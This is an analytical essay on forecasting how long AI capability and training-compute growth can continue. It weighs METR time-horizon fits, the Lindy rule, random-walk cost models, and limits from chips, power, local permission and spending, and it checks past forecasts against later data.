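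People have predicted the end of Moore's law many times. Around 1980, many engineers expected that light could not print features much smaller than a micrometre. In its 2001 roadmap, the industry warned that it could hit a "Red Brick Wall" as early as 2003. Transistor density kept doubling every two years until the pace slowed in 2014, by which time it had risen about 45-fold from its 2003 level. The 2003 date was about right for clock speeds, but anyone who planned for density growth to end then was about a decade early.

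In the most recent example, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's task lengths for the 15 models that had set records up to November 2025. The curve is steepest at 6 June 2025, so by this estimate the slowdown had already begun. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its steepest point. The best models of mid-2025 managed tasks of roughly 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes.

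The curve fitted those 15 models closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. METR, however, had fitted the logarithm of task length, so it was not trying to minimise errors in minutes. Both errors are much smaller than the uncertainty in the data. METR's 95 per cent interval for the newest model in the sample, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

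Newer results soon contradicted the ceiling estimated by Ge and colleagues. Their paper, dated 9 February 2026, left out Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added in December with an estimated task length of 289 minutes. That result alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, because its interval started at 110 minutes. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its task length as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

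METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about 310 minutes, still slightly below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. In May METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Cotra, who works at METR, also guessed too low by extending the trend. Her median forecast in January was 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

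Ge and colleagues presented their curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not as a firm forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They also proposed a second model, which multiplies two logistic curves to get capability, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for the reasoning that developers began to train into models in 2024. A product of several such curves can look exponential for a long time, as each new technique takes over from one that is levelling off. The airspeed record kept rising in the same way when jet engines took over from propellers. Under this model, growth ends when new techniques stop arriving, and Ge and colleagues say that this can be predicted only from knowledge of the field.

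With only those two techniques, the second model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Results since then do not show this flattening. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

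A forecaster may also have a specific reason to expect a slowdown. In *METR Time Horizons*, an online discussion from early 2026, one contributor suggested that progress had been unusually fast while reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, used little compute, and that it would slow once this training took up a significant share. So far, one developer's models have instead improved faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

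Testing curves on data left out of the fitting is a better way to choose between them than checking which one comes closest to the data used to fit them. Epoch AI ran this kind of test on several types of curve. Three of its four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. *Position*, a later version of the paper by Ge and colleagues, calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts in general.

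### Trends that stopped without warning

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has made the opposite point, that some trends stop abruptly, as clock speeds and aircraft speeds did. A forecaster who took the failed predictions above as evidence that trends continue would have missed both stops.

Growth can be close to stopping even when the curve shows no visible bend. A logistic curve that starts out growing 40 per cent a year takes about 13 years to rise from a tenth of its ceiling to nine-tenths. Clock speeds and the airspeed record did not flatten that gradually. Clock speeds were rising faster than their long-run average just before they stalled, and the airspeed record rose 83 per cent in the nine years before it levelled off.

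In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that it was premature to conclude that larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, because nobody had shown that developers had tried many new ideas and failed. Many people had drawn that conclusion in late 2024, after news reports that three leading developers were having trouble with their next models. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor also advised against relying on industry insiders, because they know at most a few months more than outsiders and have a commercial interest in what they predict. They considered whether larger models make business sense more important than whether they are technically feasible, and the history of Concorde supports giving the business question a lot of weight.

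In May 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten responded to the general argument from S-curves, agreeing that every exponential must flatten eventually but objecting that this is no reason to expect it now. He argues that the best forecast comes from understanding the process, as a good engineer and a good economist could have done for aircraft speeds. He therefore thinks anyone who expects AI to stop short of some level should either present a model of what will stop it or accept a default forecast for processes we don't understand.

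### The Lindy rule

Alexander proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. The rule follows from one assumption, that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life, so the fraction of its life already over, u, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

If the trend is T years old, its total life is T ÷ u. It will last at least s more years if T ÷ u is at least T + s, which means that u is at most T ÷ (T + s). Since all values of u are equally likely:

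chance of lasting at least s more years = T ÷ (T + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. Its chance of lasting two more years is 7 ÷ (7 + 2), or 78 per cent. The median remaining life equals the trend's current age, seven years. The average is infinite under this formula, because very long lives remain fairly likely, although Alexander also describes seven years as the average. There is a 25 per cent chance that the trend lasts more than another 21 years, and an equal chance that it ends within two years and four months.

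The answer depends heavily on the start date.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 4 years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952, first models in the compute data | 74 years | 3% | 5% | 74 years |
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 13% | 22% | 14 years |
| 2018, slower growth at the frontier | 8 years | 20% | 33% | 8 years |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 36% | 7 years |
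| 2024, first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 67% | 2 years |

Training compute has grown ever since 1952, so we can count from that date when asking whether it will stop growing altogether. But to ask whether it will keep growing at its recent rate, we have to count from around 2018, when that rate last changed.

The formula also assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 2, a seven-year-old trend would have a 40 per cent chance of ending within two years, and a median of 2.9 years left. Alexander wonders what the assumption means in the case of AI.

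The assumption that we are observing the boom at a random moment is also doubtful. People tend to ask how long a boom will last when it is already large and expensive, and by then it may be closer to its end than it would be at a random moment.

In 2003, when the data showed clock speeds rising for 25 years, the Lindy rule would have given the rise a 7 per cent chance of ending within two years. In 1965, after 59 years of rising airspeed records, it would have given that trend a 3 per cent chance of ending within two years. Two such unlikely endings do not refute the rule. But anyone who knew what chip engineers knew about voltage in 2003 should have put the chance for clock speeds well above 7 per cent.

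### A random walk fitted to 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond take a different approach, which sets no end date. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + random shock

The forecast extends the average change of the last m years. When a forecaster fits a fixed trend line instead, a bad year is only a temporary departure from the line. In a random walk its effect is permanent, and later changes start from the new level. If σ is the typical size of a shock, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is:

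squared error = σ² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from error in measuring the past trend, which the forecast repeats every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back, and beyond that point the second is larger.

For solar panels, σ is 0.15. The table gives the typical factor (one standard deviation) by which a forecast would be too high or too low.

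| Years ahead | With 33 years of past changes | With 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 5 | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| 10 | 1.7x | 2.3x |
| 20 | 2.3x | 4.5x |

Real errors are larger, partly because good and bad years tend to come in runs. With 33 years of data, allowing for this raises the ten-year factor from 1.7x to 2.1x. With short records, forecasters also have to allow for a poor estimate of σ.

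To test the method, Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies as if from various past dates. Each forecast used only five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. Once they allowed for runs of good and bad years, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Some of the trends broke during the period, so the errors include the effect of such breaks. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there was little data.

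*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts based on how much an industry had produced and found them only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time alone. When one kind of forecast was far off, the other usually was too, and in the same direction.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. Their fitted line gives a σ of about 0.32 for a technology that improves 1.49x a year, as the price-performance of AI chips has. With nine years of data, the central forecast for five years ahead is a 7.3-fold improvement, with roughly a two in three chance of a result between 3-fold and 18-fold. The range is this wide even if nothing stops the trend.

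That calculation covers only one of the factors behind AI compute. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, and they warn that an industry's output seems more likely than its costs to depart from exponential growth. They note that a 1980 forecast for nuclear power based only on past production would have been far too optimistic. We can infer little from their record of reliable cost forecasts about how long spending on AI compute can keep rising.

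### Why famous stalls cannot give a base rate

The precedents, from clock speeds to particle accelerators, are about ten cases in which growth slowed or stopped. To use them as a reference class, a set of past cases that gives a base rate, a forecaster would also need the total years of growth across all comparable trends. All growth ends eventually, so the useful figure is the number of endings per year of growth. Ten endings in 200 years of growth would mean a 5 per cent chance of an ending each year, while ten in 2,000 years would mean 0.5 per cent.

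Nobody knows which figure is closer, because people who write about stalls have little reason to collect trends that continued. Alexander's examples are also a biased sample, because he chose cases where forecasts of a slowdown had failed.

Farmer and Lafond's collection is broader, but it over-represents successes. They started with 66 technologies, which they chose mainly because data were available, and dropped the 13, including nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant improvement. That was reasonable for a study of how technologies improve, but it makes the remaining 53 a poor guide to how often a promising technology disappoints.

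The count also depends on which measure is treated as the trend. In chipmaking after 2003, clock speed stalled, the speed of a single program grew more slowly, and transistor density kept doubling steadily for about another decade. To get a fair sample, a researcher would have to choose the measures first, list every technology that was growing fast at some chosen date, and only then look up what happened next.

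## Which limits apply to AI compute in 2026

Forecasters cannot tell from past figures alone when AI compute will stop growing at its recent pace, so they have to look at what the growth depends on. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Whether growth has slowed further is not yet clear from Epoch AI's figures, partly because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its newest generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

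The largest single sites have grown faster. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Pilz and colleagues had measured growth of 2.5x a year for leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest site was SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Its planned capacity for July was 1.1 million H100 equivalents.

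Epoch AI projects no larger site until October 2027, when a Google DeepMind campus should reach 2 million. Meta's Hyperion should follow with 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The largest site would then have grown 2.2x a year from July 2026, whereas the earlier rate would give about 6.5 million by the same date. The projection is weak evidence of a slowdown, because it includes only sites that Epoch AI has found, and companies sometimes build very quickly. Several other sites were due to reach about 1 million by the end of 2026, so total capacity can keep growing even while the largest site does not.

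Spending by the leading developers is rising faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Not all of the extra money bought more computing power, because the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30 per cent in early 2026.

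### How the factors fit together

A forecaster can calculate a run's training compute from the world's total capacity:

training compute = world capacity × developer's share × part of that share used for the run × length of the run × utilisation

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute capacity roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's capacity grew about 4x, so its share of the total grew about 1.33x. The length of training runs has grown 1.4x a year. If the other two factors stay constant, these rates multiply to 5.6x a year, a little above the measured trend of 5x.

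Training compute would grow 4x a year if training runs stopped getting longer, and 3x if the developer's share also stopped rising. If sales of new computing power keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in world capacity will gradually slow to that rate. Growth in training compute could therefore fall by about half even if no shortage got worse.

The world's AI computing capacity depends on how much companies spend, how much computing power a dollar buys, and whether companies can get chips, electricity and building permits. The table pairs each factor with the earlier case that most resembles it.

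| Factor | Present growth | Nearest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on data centres and chips | About 1.7x a year at the hyperscalers | British railways in the 1840s | Most buyers have other profits, but chips lose value much faster than track |
| Price-performance | 1.49x a year | Moore's law | Most of the gains come from chip design, not smaller transistors |
| Run length | 1.4x a year, until about 2027 | Savings from tighter chip layouts, nearly used up by 1975 | Developers can train on more chips instead |
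| Leading developers' share | About 1.3x a year at OpenAI | Laboratories that waited longer between supercomputers, 2008–2013 | Developers can outbid other users |
| Chips and memory | 2.5x a year in new computing power | The late arrival of EUV lithography | Fast memory has fewer substitutes |
| Power | 2.3x a year at the largest site, about 1.4x for all US data centres | American reactors in the 1970s | Data centres can use several sources of power |
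| Permission | 86 projects cancelled or badly delayed, January to October 2026 | The 1973 ban on supersonic flights over land | Rules vary by place, so developers can move |

Financing does not currently seem to be the tightest of these limits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers.

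### Run length

A developer that starts a run later has less time to train but can use better chips and algorithms throughout. If better algorithms count as extra hardware, the developer gets:

effective compute ∝ G^(starting date in years) × length of the run

G is the yearly improvement in hardware and algorithms combined. For a fixed finishing date, effective compute is highest when:

length in months = 12 ÷ ln G

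Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and price-performance 1.35x, so G is about 4 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. The 90 per cent interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2x to 6x a year. Faster progress makes long runs less worthwhile, so the limit on run length would fall if AI tools sped up research on algorithms.

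Runs are on course to reach this length around May 2027, so from December 2026 longer runs would add only about 15 per cent more training compute. Developers could make up for the loss by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites.

Moore's 1975 forecast for tighter chip layouts is an encouraging precedent, because he measured how little room was left to tighten them and was roughly right about the slowdown that followed. The estimate for run length is less precise, with an interval of about four years for the date.

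### Developers' share of world compute

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 per cent of the AI computing power in operation. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The industry had sold about 20 million by then, but nobody knows exactly how many were already running. Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) often infers their compute from electricity capacity and spending.

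Even counting the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, the five leading developers probably used less than half of total AI compute. The rest ran smaller companies' models and other systems, such as those that choose which posts and ads people see. The leading developers can therefore keep increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole for some time by taking over more of the existing supply.

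Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of world AI compute capacity and grow 4x a year while world capacity grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. If world capacity grew only 2.5x a year, they would reach 80 per cent in about three years. After that, they could grow only as fast as world capacity. For their compute to keep growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year.

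OpenAI's plans already imply slower growth. Its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. The company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow 2.5x a year.

Some deals only move compute between leading developers. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal raises Anthropic's share but leaves the three companies' combined share unchanged.

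Training also competes with paying customers for the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. More efficient hardware helps, since the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6x. But a developer without enough chips to serve its users may use fewer for its next training run.

Government laboratories kept the TOP500 total on trend by waiting longer between purchases, until this stopped working in 2013. Similarly, if the largest training runs use a rising share of AI chips, people who look only at those runs could miss a slowdown in chip production.

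### Chips and memory

To make AI chips, companies such as Nvidia and Google need processors from a leading-edge factory (usually TSMC's), high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the two. Memory now accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Memory also limits how many AI models can run at once. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents using frontier models.

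Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but output can jump when a new design enters production. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips were also faster, the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents, a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

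Jumps like this depend on factories that already exist. TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than three years from the start of construction to volume production, so a similar one started today would add little before 2030.

When EUV lithography arrived late, chipmakers were able to work around the delay at a higher cost. High-bandwidth memory has fewer good substitutes, although developers can use less of it by storing numbers in fewer bits. Shortages in the next few years seem more likely to raise prices and slow the growth of AI compute than to stop it.

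### Power

The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months, which is growth of 2.3x a year. Its computing power has grown 3.3x a year, so computing power per watt has improved by about 1.4x a year. At that rate, if sales of computing power grow 2.5x a year, each year's new chips will need about 1.8x as much electricity as the previous year's.

Developers usually need one to two years to build a data centre, but electrical equipment can take longer to arrive. Before 2020, buyers waited two to two and a half years for a transformer, but now wait up to five, according to The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* gives an average of more than three years for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid.

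Gas turbines are scarce too, and the consultancy Deloitte does not expect new gas plants before the 2030s unless their developers have already contracted for equipment. New power plants also have to wait for a grid connection, and *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) puts the median time from application to operation at about five years. SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that data centres in several metropolitan areas wait seven to ten years for their own connections.

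These waits are recent. Cleanview's *Amazon is building 44 GW of data centers* reports that for 15 years Amazon built nearly all of its American data centres in Virginia, Oregon and Ohio, on standard contracts with utilities that had spare power. Then, within two years, its utilities in all three states ran out of spare power. Amazon has since started projects in 13 other states, which account for 27 of the 44 gigawatts it is developing. Power companies are building 17.5 gigawatts of gas plants to supply Amazon.

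Other companies have also got around the shortages by ordering transformers before they finish planning a site, paying deposits to hold a place in the queue, and buying from Chinese manufacturers. Some generate their own electricity, though Latitude Media (2026) reported that only 3 per cent of the data centres due in 2026 would rely entirely on their own power plants.

American nuclear reactors are the nearest precedent, because their construction times also lengthened while orders were at their peak. But a data-centre developer can often change its power source or move to another site, whereas a utility that had started a reactor had few alternatives to finishing it. The developer's options usually cost more, but AI companies can afford them because idle chips cost far more than electricity.

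If power ran short, chip sales might not show it at first. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Bloomberg columnist's warning that AI companies could end up with more chips than their working data centres could use. Estimates based on chip sales would then overstate the usable computing power.

### Permission

Local opposition has become a common reason for delay. In a report cited by Madison Mills, Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, 76 of them because of local opposition. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, only 14 per cent of Americans said they would support an AI data centre in their community.

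The developers of Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, applied to build two gas-fired power plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials calculated that the plants could emit 521 and 388 tons. The state also received about 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit much less.

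The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline. New Mexico had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review in May. Oracle told investors in June that its customer would receive capacity in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029. Oracle later issued a force majeure notice to protect itself financially from a delay or cancellation.

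Knuhtsen and colleagues consider such cases rare. They argue that opposition mostly stops proposals that have no equipment on order and no grid connection. For example, Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban that the governor vetoed in April, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts in the state. They wrote this in June, before voters in Texas, Ohio and Georgia elected governors who had promised pauses.

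The 1973 American ban on supersonic flights over land also came from opposition by people who had to live with the noise and got little in return. But it covered the whole country, whereas data-centre rules vary by state and county. AI companies can often use computing power from far away, so local bans mainly move construction elsewhere. A national pause on data-centre construction would be much closer to the supersonic ban.

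### The claim that half of 2026's data centres would fail to open on time

The data company Sightline Climate (2026) forecast that 30 to 50 per cent of the data centre capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not be ready by the end of the year. Its sample covered about 140 large projects totalling at least 16 gigawatts, of which only 5 gigawatts were under construction. The company had counted just nine cancellations, so it was mostly forecasting delays. Many news outlets based a broader claim on this forecast, reporting that up to half of the American data centres planned for 2026 would be late or cancelled.

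In April, Bloomberg reported figures for the United States. According to Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026), developers planned to open 12 gigawatts there in 2026, but only a third was under construction. Other outlets confused the two sets of figures. TechSpot (2026) applied the worldwide forecast of 30 to 50 per cent to American data centres and included cancellations. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, attributed the worldwide forecast to a recent report by the firm Currence.

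Delays on this scale are fairly common. Goldman Sachs found that, historically, only about 72 per cent of data centres due within the next four quarters opened on time. In 2025, 26 per cent of the projects that Sightline Climate tracked were late, yet additions reached a record of nearly 6 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If half of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were late, the other 8 gigawatts would still exceed that record by about a third.

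Sightline Climate's sample also seems to have missed a lot of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 per cent for hyperscalers' own sites and by less than 5 per cent for rented ones. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it has an interest in discrediting Sightline Climate's claim, but Amazon's figures support its criticism. ServerNews' *AWS пытается удержать свою облачную корону, наращивая мощности ЦОД* reports that Amazon's cloud business added 3.8 gigawatts in the year to October 2025, nearly two-thirds of what Sightline Climate counted for the whole world in 2025.

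Evidence from later in 2026 also contradicts the claim. CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* (2026) reports that in October Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of American data centre capacity at the end of the year by 5 gigawatts, to 64. Goldman expected data centres' power demand to grow by 12 gigawatts in 2026, as much as the entire capacity in Bloomberg's report, though the two figures measure slightly different things. The largest AI sites also seem to have opened roughly on schedule. Epoch AI's June projections implied that the two biggest would have a total of about 2.1 million H100 equivalents in November, and its November figures give the same total.

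Some projects were certainly late, but a full count won't be possible until the year is over. Inexperienced developers often set unrealistic dates. In New Jersey, a company that had never built an American data centre promised the first 50 megawatts in four months and needed 10 or 11, which was still fast. According to The Week, first-time developers are building almost half of the American data centre pipeline. The consortium behind Washington State's abandoned nuclear reactors was similarly inexperienced.

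The delays may have more effect in 2027. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 by 5 gigawatts, but cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by 5 gigawatts, to 90. It therefore expects developers to add 26 gigawatts during 2027, down from 36 in its earlier forecast.

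## Forecasts that start from a limit on spending

Late data centres can hold back growth for a year or two, but growth could also end because the next training run costs too much. Since 2018, several forecasters have tried to work out when that will happen. They take the cost of the largest run today, the rate at which that cost is rising, and a spending ceiling, the largest sum they think anyone would pay for one project. The date follows from:

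years until the ceiling = ln(ceiling ÷ cost today) ÷ ln(g ÷ p)

Here g is the yearly growth factor of training compute and p is that of price-performance, so cost grows by a factor of g ÷ p each year. Forecasters usually base the spending limit on past projects, most often the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

The faster the cost grows, the less the choice of ceiling matters. The cost would reach a ceiling ten times as high only 1.1 years later if it grew 8x a year, and 2.5 years later if it grew 2.5x a year.

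### Carey's $200 billion training run

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) applied this method to the trend OpenAI had published two months earlier. Carey assumed that training compute was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold in just under a year. Computing had become ten times cheaper every 4 years over the long run, but only every 12 years recently. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest training run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

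Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, which he estimated had cost about $10 million. To reach that figure, he took the cost of its final run at Google's public cloud prices, about $35 million, guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that, and added an allowance for earlier experiments.

Carey based the ceiling on the richest possible buyer, the US government, and assumed that it might spend 1 per cent of GDP, or $200 billion, on one run. That is 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, or 4.3 tenfold increases, which would take five to six years. Companies would have to stop sooner. Amazon and Google each spent roughly $20 billion a year on research and development, a sum the trend would reach in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Even hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would delay these limits by only three or four years.

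One step in Carey's footnotes mistakenly uses the number of years a tenfold increase takes instead of the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this hardly changes the conclusion. Cost then grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and the government reaches its limit after 4.5 to 5.5 years.

Carey presented these dates as upper bounds, since the trend could end earlier for other reasons. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more confident, telling a congressional hearing that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware, a prediction Carey called bold.

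### Lohn and Musser's comparison with large science projects

In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) priced the same trend using list prices for Google's TPU chips. A petaFLOPS-day (8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) cost about $450. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million to train if the chips had run at peak speed throughout. By the end of 2021, the trend implied a training run costing more than $450 million. The table shows when the cost of a run on this trend would have passed some well-known sums.

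| Comparison | Cost, as Lohn and Musser give it | Date the trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | about $20 trillion or more | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would have made little difference. The trend would have reached US GDP five months later if computing power per dollar had doubled every four years, and eleven months later if it had doubled every two. Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest.

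They described two limits besides cost. AI chips were in short supply, and they considered data traffic between processors arguably the main obstacle to training larger models.

They also suspected that the trend had already broken. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, well below the trend line's 20,000 when it was released. They expected growth to slow rather than stop abruptly, and thought that future progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute.

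### What Apollo and the Manhattan Project cost

Carey put NASA's spending in the Apollo years at about 0.5 per cent of GDP, while Lohn and Musser put Apollo alone at 2.2 per cent. The two figures cannot both be right, since Apollo was only part of NASA's spending.

Lohn and Musser cite the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). In that report, Apollo accounted for 2.2 per cent of *federal spending* and 0.4 per cent of GDP in its peak year. In 1966 NASA received $4.5 billion, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo, and Carey gives that year's GDP as $815 billion. NASA's share of GDP was therefore 0.55 per cent and Apollo's was 0.37 per cent, consistent with the report's 0.4 per cent.

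A broader definition of Apollo does not explain the difference. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* includes buildings, salaries and overheads, and its total of $25.8 billion is a third higher than NASA's. Raising the 1966 figure by a third gives about 0.5 per cent of GDP. Carey was right about NASA, and Lohn and Musser's figure for Apollo is roughly five times too high.

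The mistake barely affects the forecast. At 0.4 per cent of GDP, a year of Apollo would have cost about $80 billion instead of $450 billion, and the trend would have passed that amount in early 2024 instead of October.

Carey's figure of 1 per cent of GDP for the Manhattan Project comes from a source that divides the project's cost over three years by the GDP of a single year. In its peak year, the project took about 0.4 per cent of GDP, the same as Apollo.

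A project's peak-year share of GDP is a better guide than its total cost to what a government could raise in time for a training run, which lasts months. Dreier calculates in *A new accounting for Apollo* that the whole lunar effort, including its preparatory missions, would cost $702 billion if it took the same share of GDP as it did then, but that spending was spread over more than a decade.

Both projects are weak evidence about how much a company would spend. The government was the only customer, it was responding to a perceived threat, and it cut spending quickly once it had what it wanted. In its budget proposal in 1973, NASA said that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money. A company that expects a training run to earn back its cost has no such stopping point. Investors in Britain's railways also expected a return, and they put in 7.3 per cent of GDP in 1847.

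### How the 2018 trend ended

The doubling every 3.4 months ended, but not because spending reached the ceiling. GPT-3, which was already below the trend, probably cost about $4.6 million to train, and Carey's limit for a company was more than four thousand times as high.

Sevilla and colleagues attributed the fast rate partly to OpenAI's mixing of small and very large models. Epoch AI pointed to early experiments that had left most of the available hardware unused, and neither explanation involves a budget running out.

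Brockman's prediction failed by a wide margin. Five more years of doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied training compute by about 205,000. According to *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 125 times Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero.

By mid-2025 the gap was much larger. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have used about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Lohn and Musser drew the trend line lower, and extending their line gives about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest known run at the time, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousandth of the lower figure.

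The cost was also far below the trend. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Lohn and Musser's trend line reaches almost that cost at the end of 2021, three and a half years earlier. At the rates Carey used, the largest run of mid-2025 would have cost more than $1 trillion.

Carey was therefore right that the trend could not last, as were Lohn and Musser. Anyone who had planned for it to continue would have overestimated the largest training run by a factor of at least a thousand. Cost did not end the trend, but neither forecast depended on it doing so, because Carey's dates were upper bounds and Lohn and Musser had also named other limits. Training compute still rose about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or roughly 4x a year, and Lohn and Musser had not expected such massive increases to continue. Developers improved their algorithms, but they also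 kept buying more compute.

The method can only give the latest date at which a particular growth rate must end. When growth slows from 11x a year to 4x, cost rises much more slowly and reaches the limit years later. The method could not have predicted the 4x rate, which was affordable but still fast enough to transform the industry.

Lohn and Musser were more accurate when they made estimates for a specific model. They imagined a GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3, and estimated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cost about $200 million. Their compute figure is within a factor of two of Nesov's estimate for the real GPT-4, though OpenAI has not disclosed that model's size.

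Their assumption about prices was also wrong. At the list price they used, a training run the size of Grok 4's would have cost $2.6 billion, more than five times Epoch AI's estimate. But at the growth rate they assumed, a fivefold error in price moves the forecast date by only about eight months.

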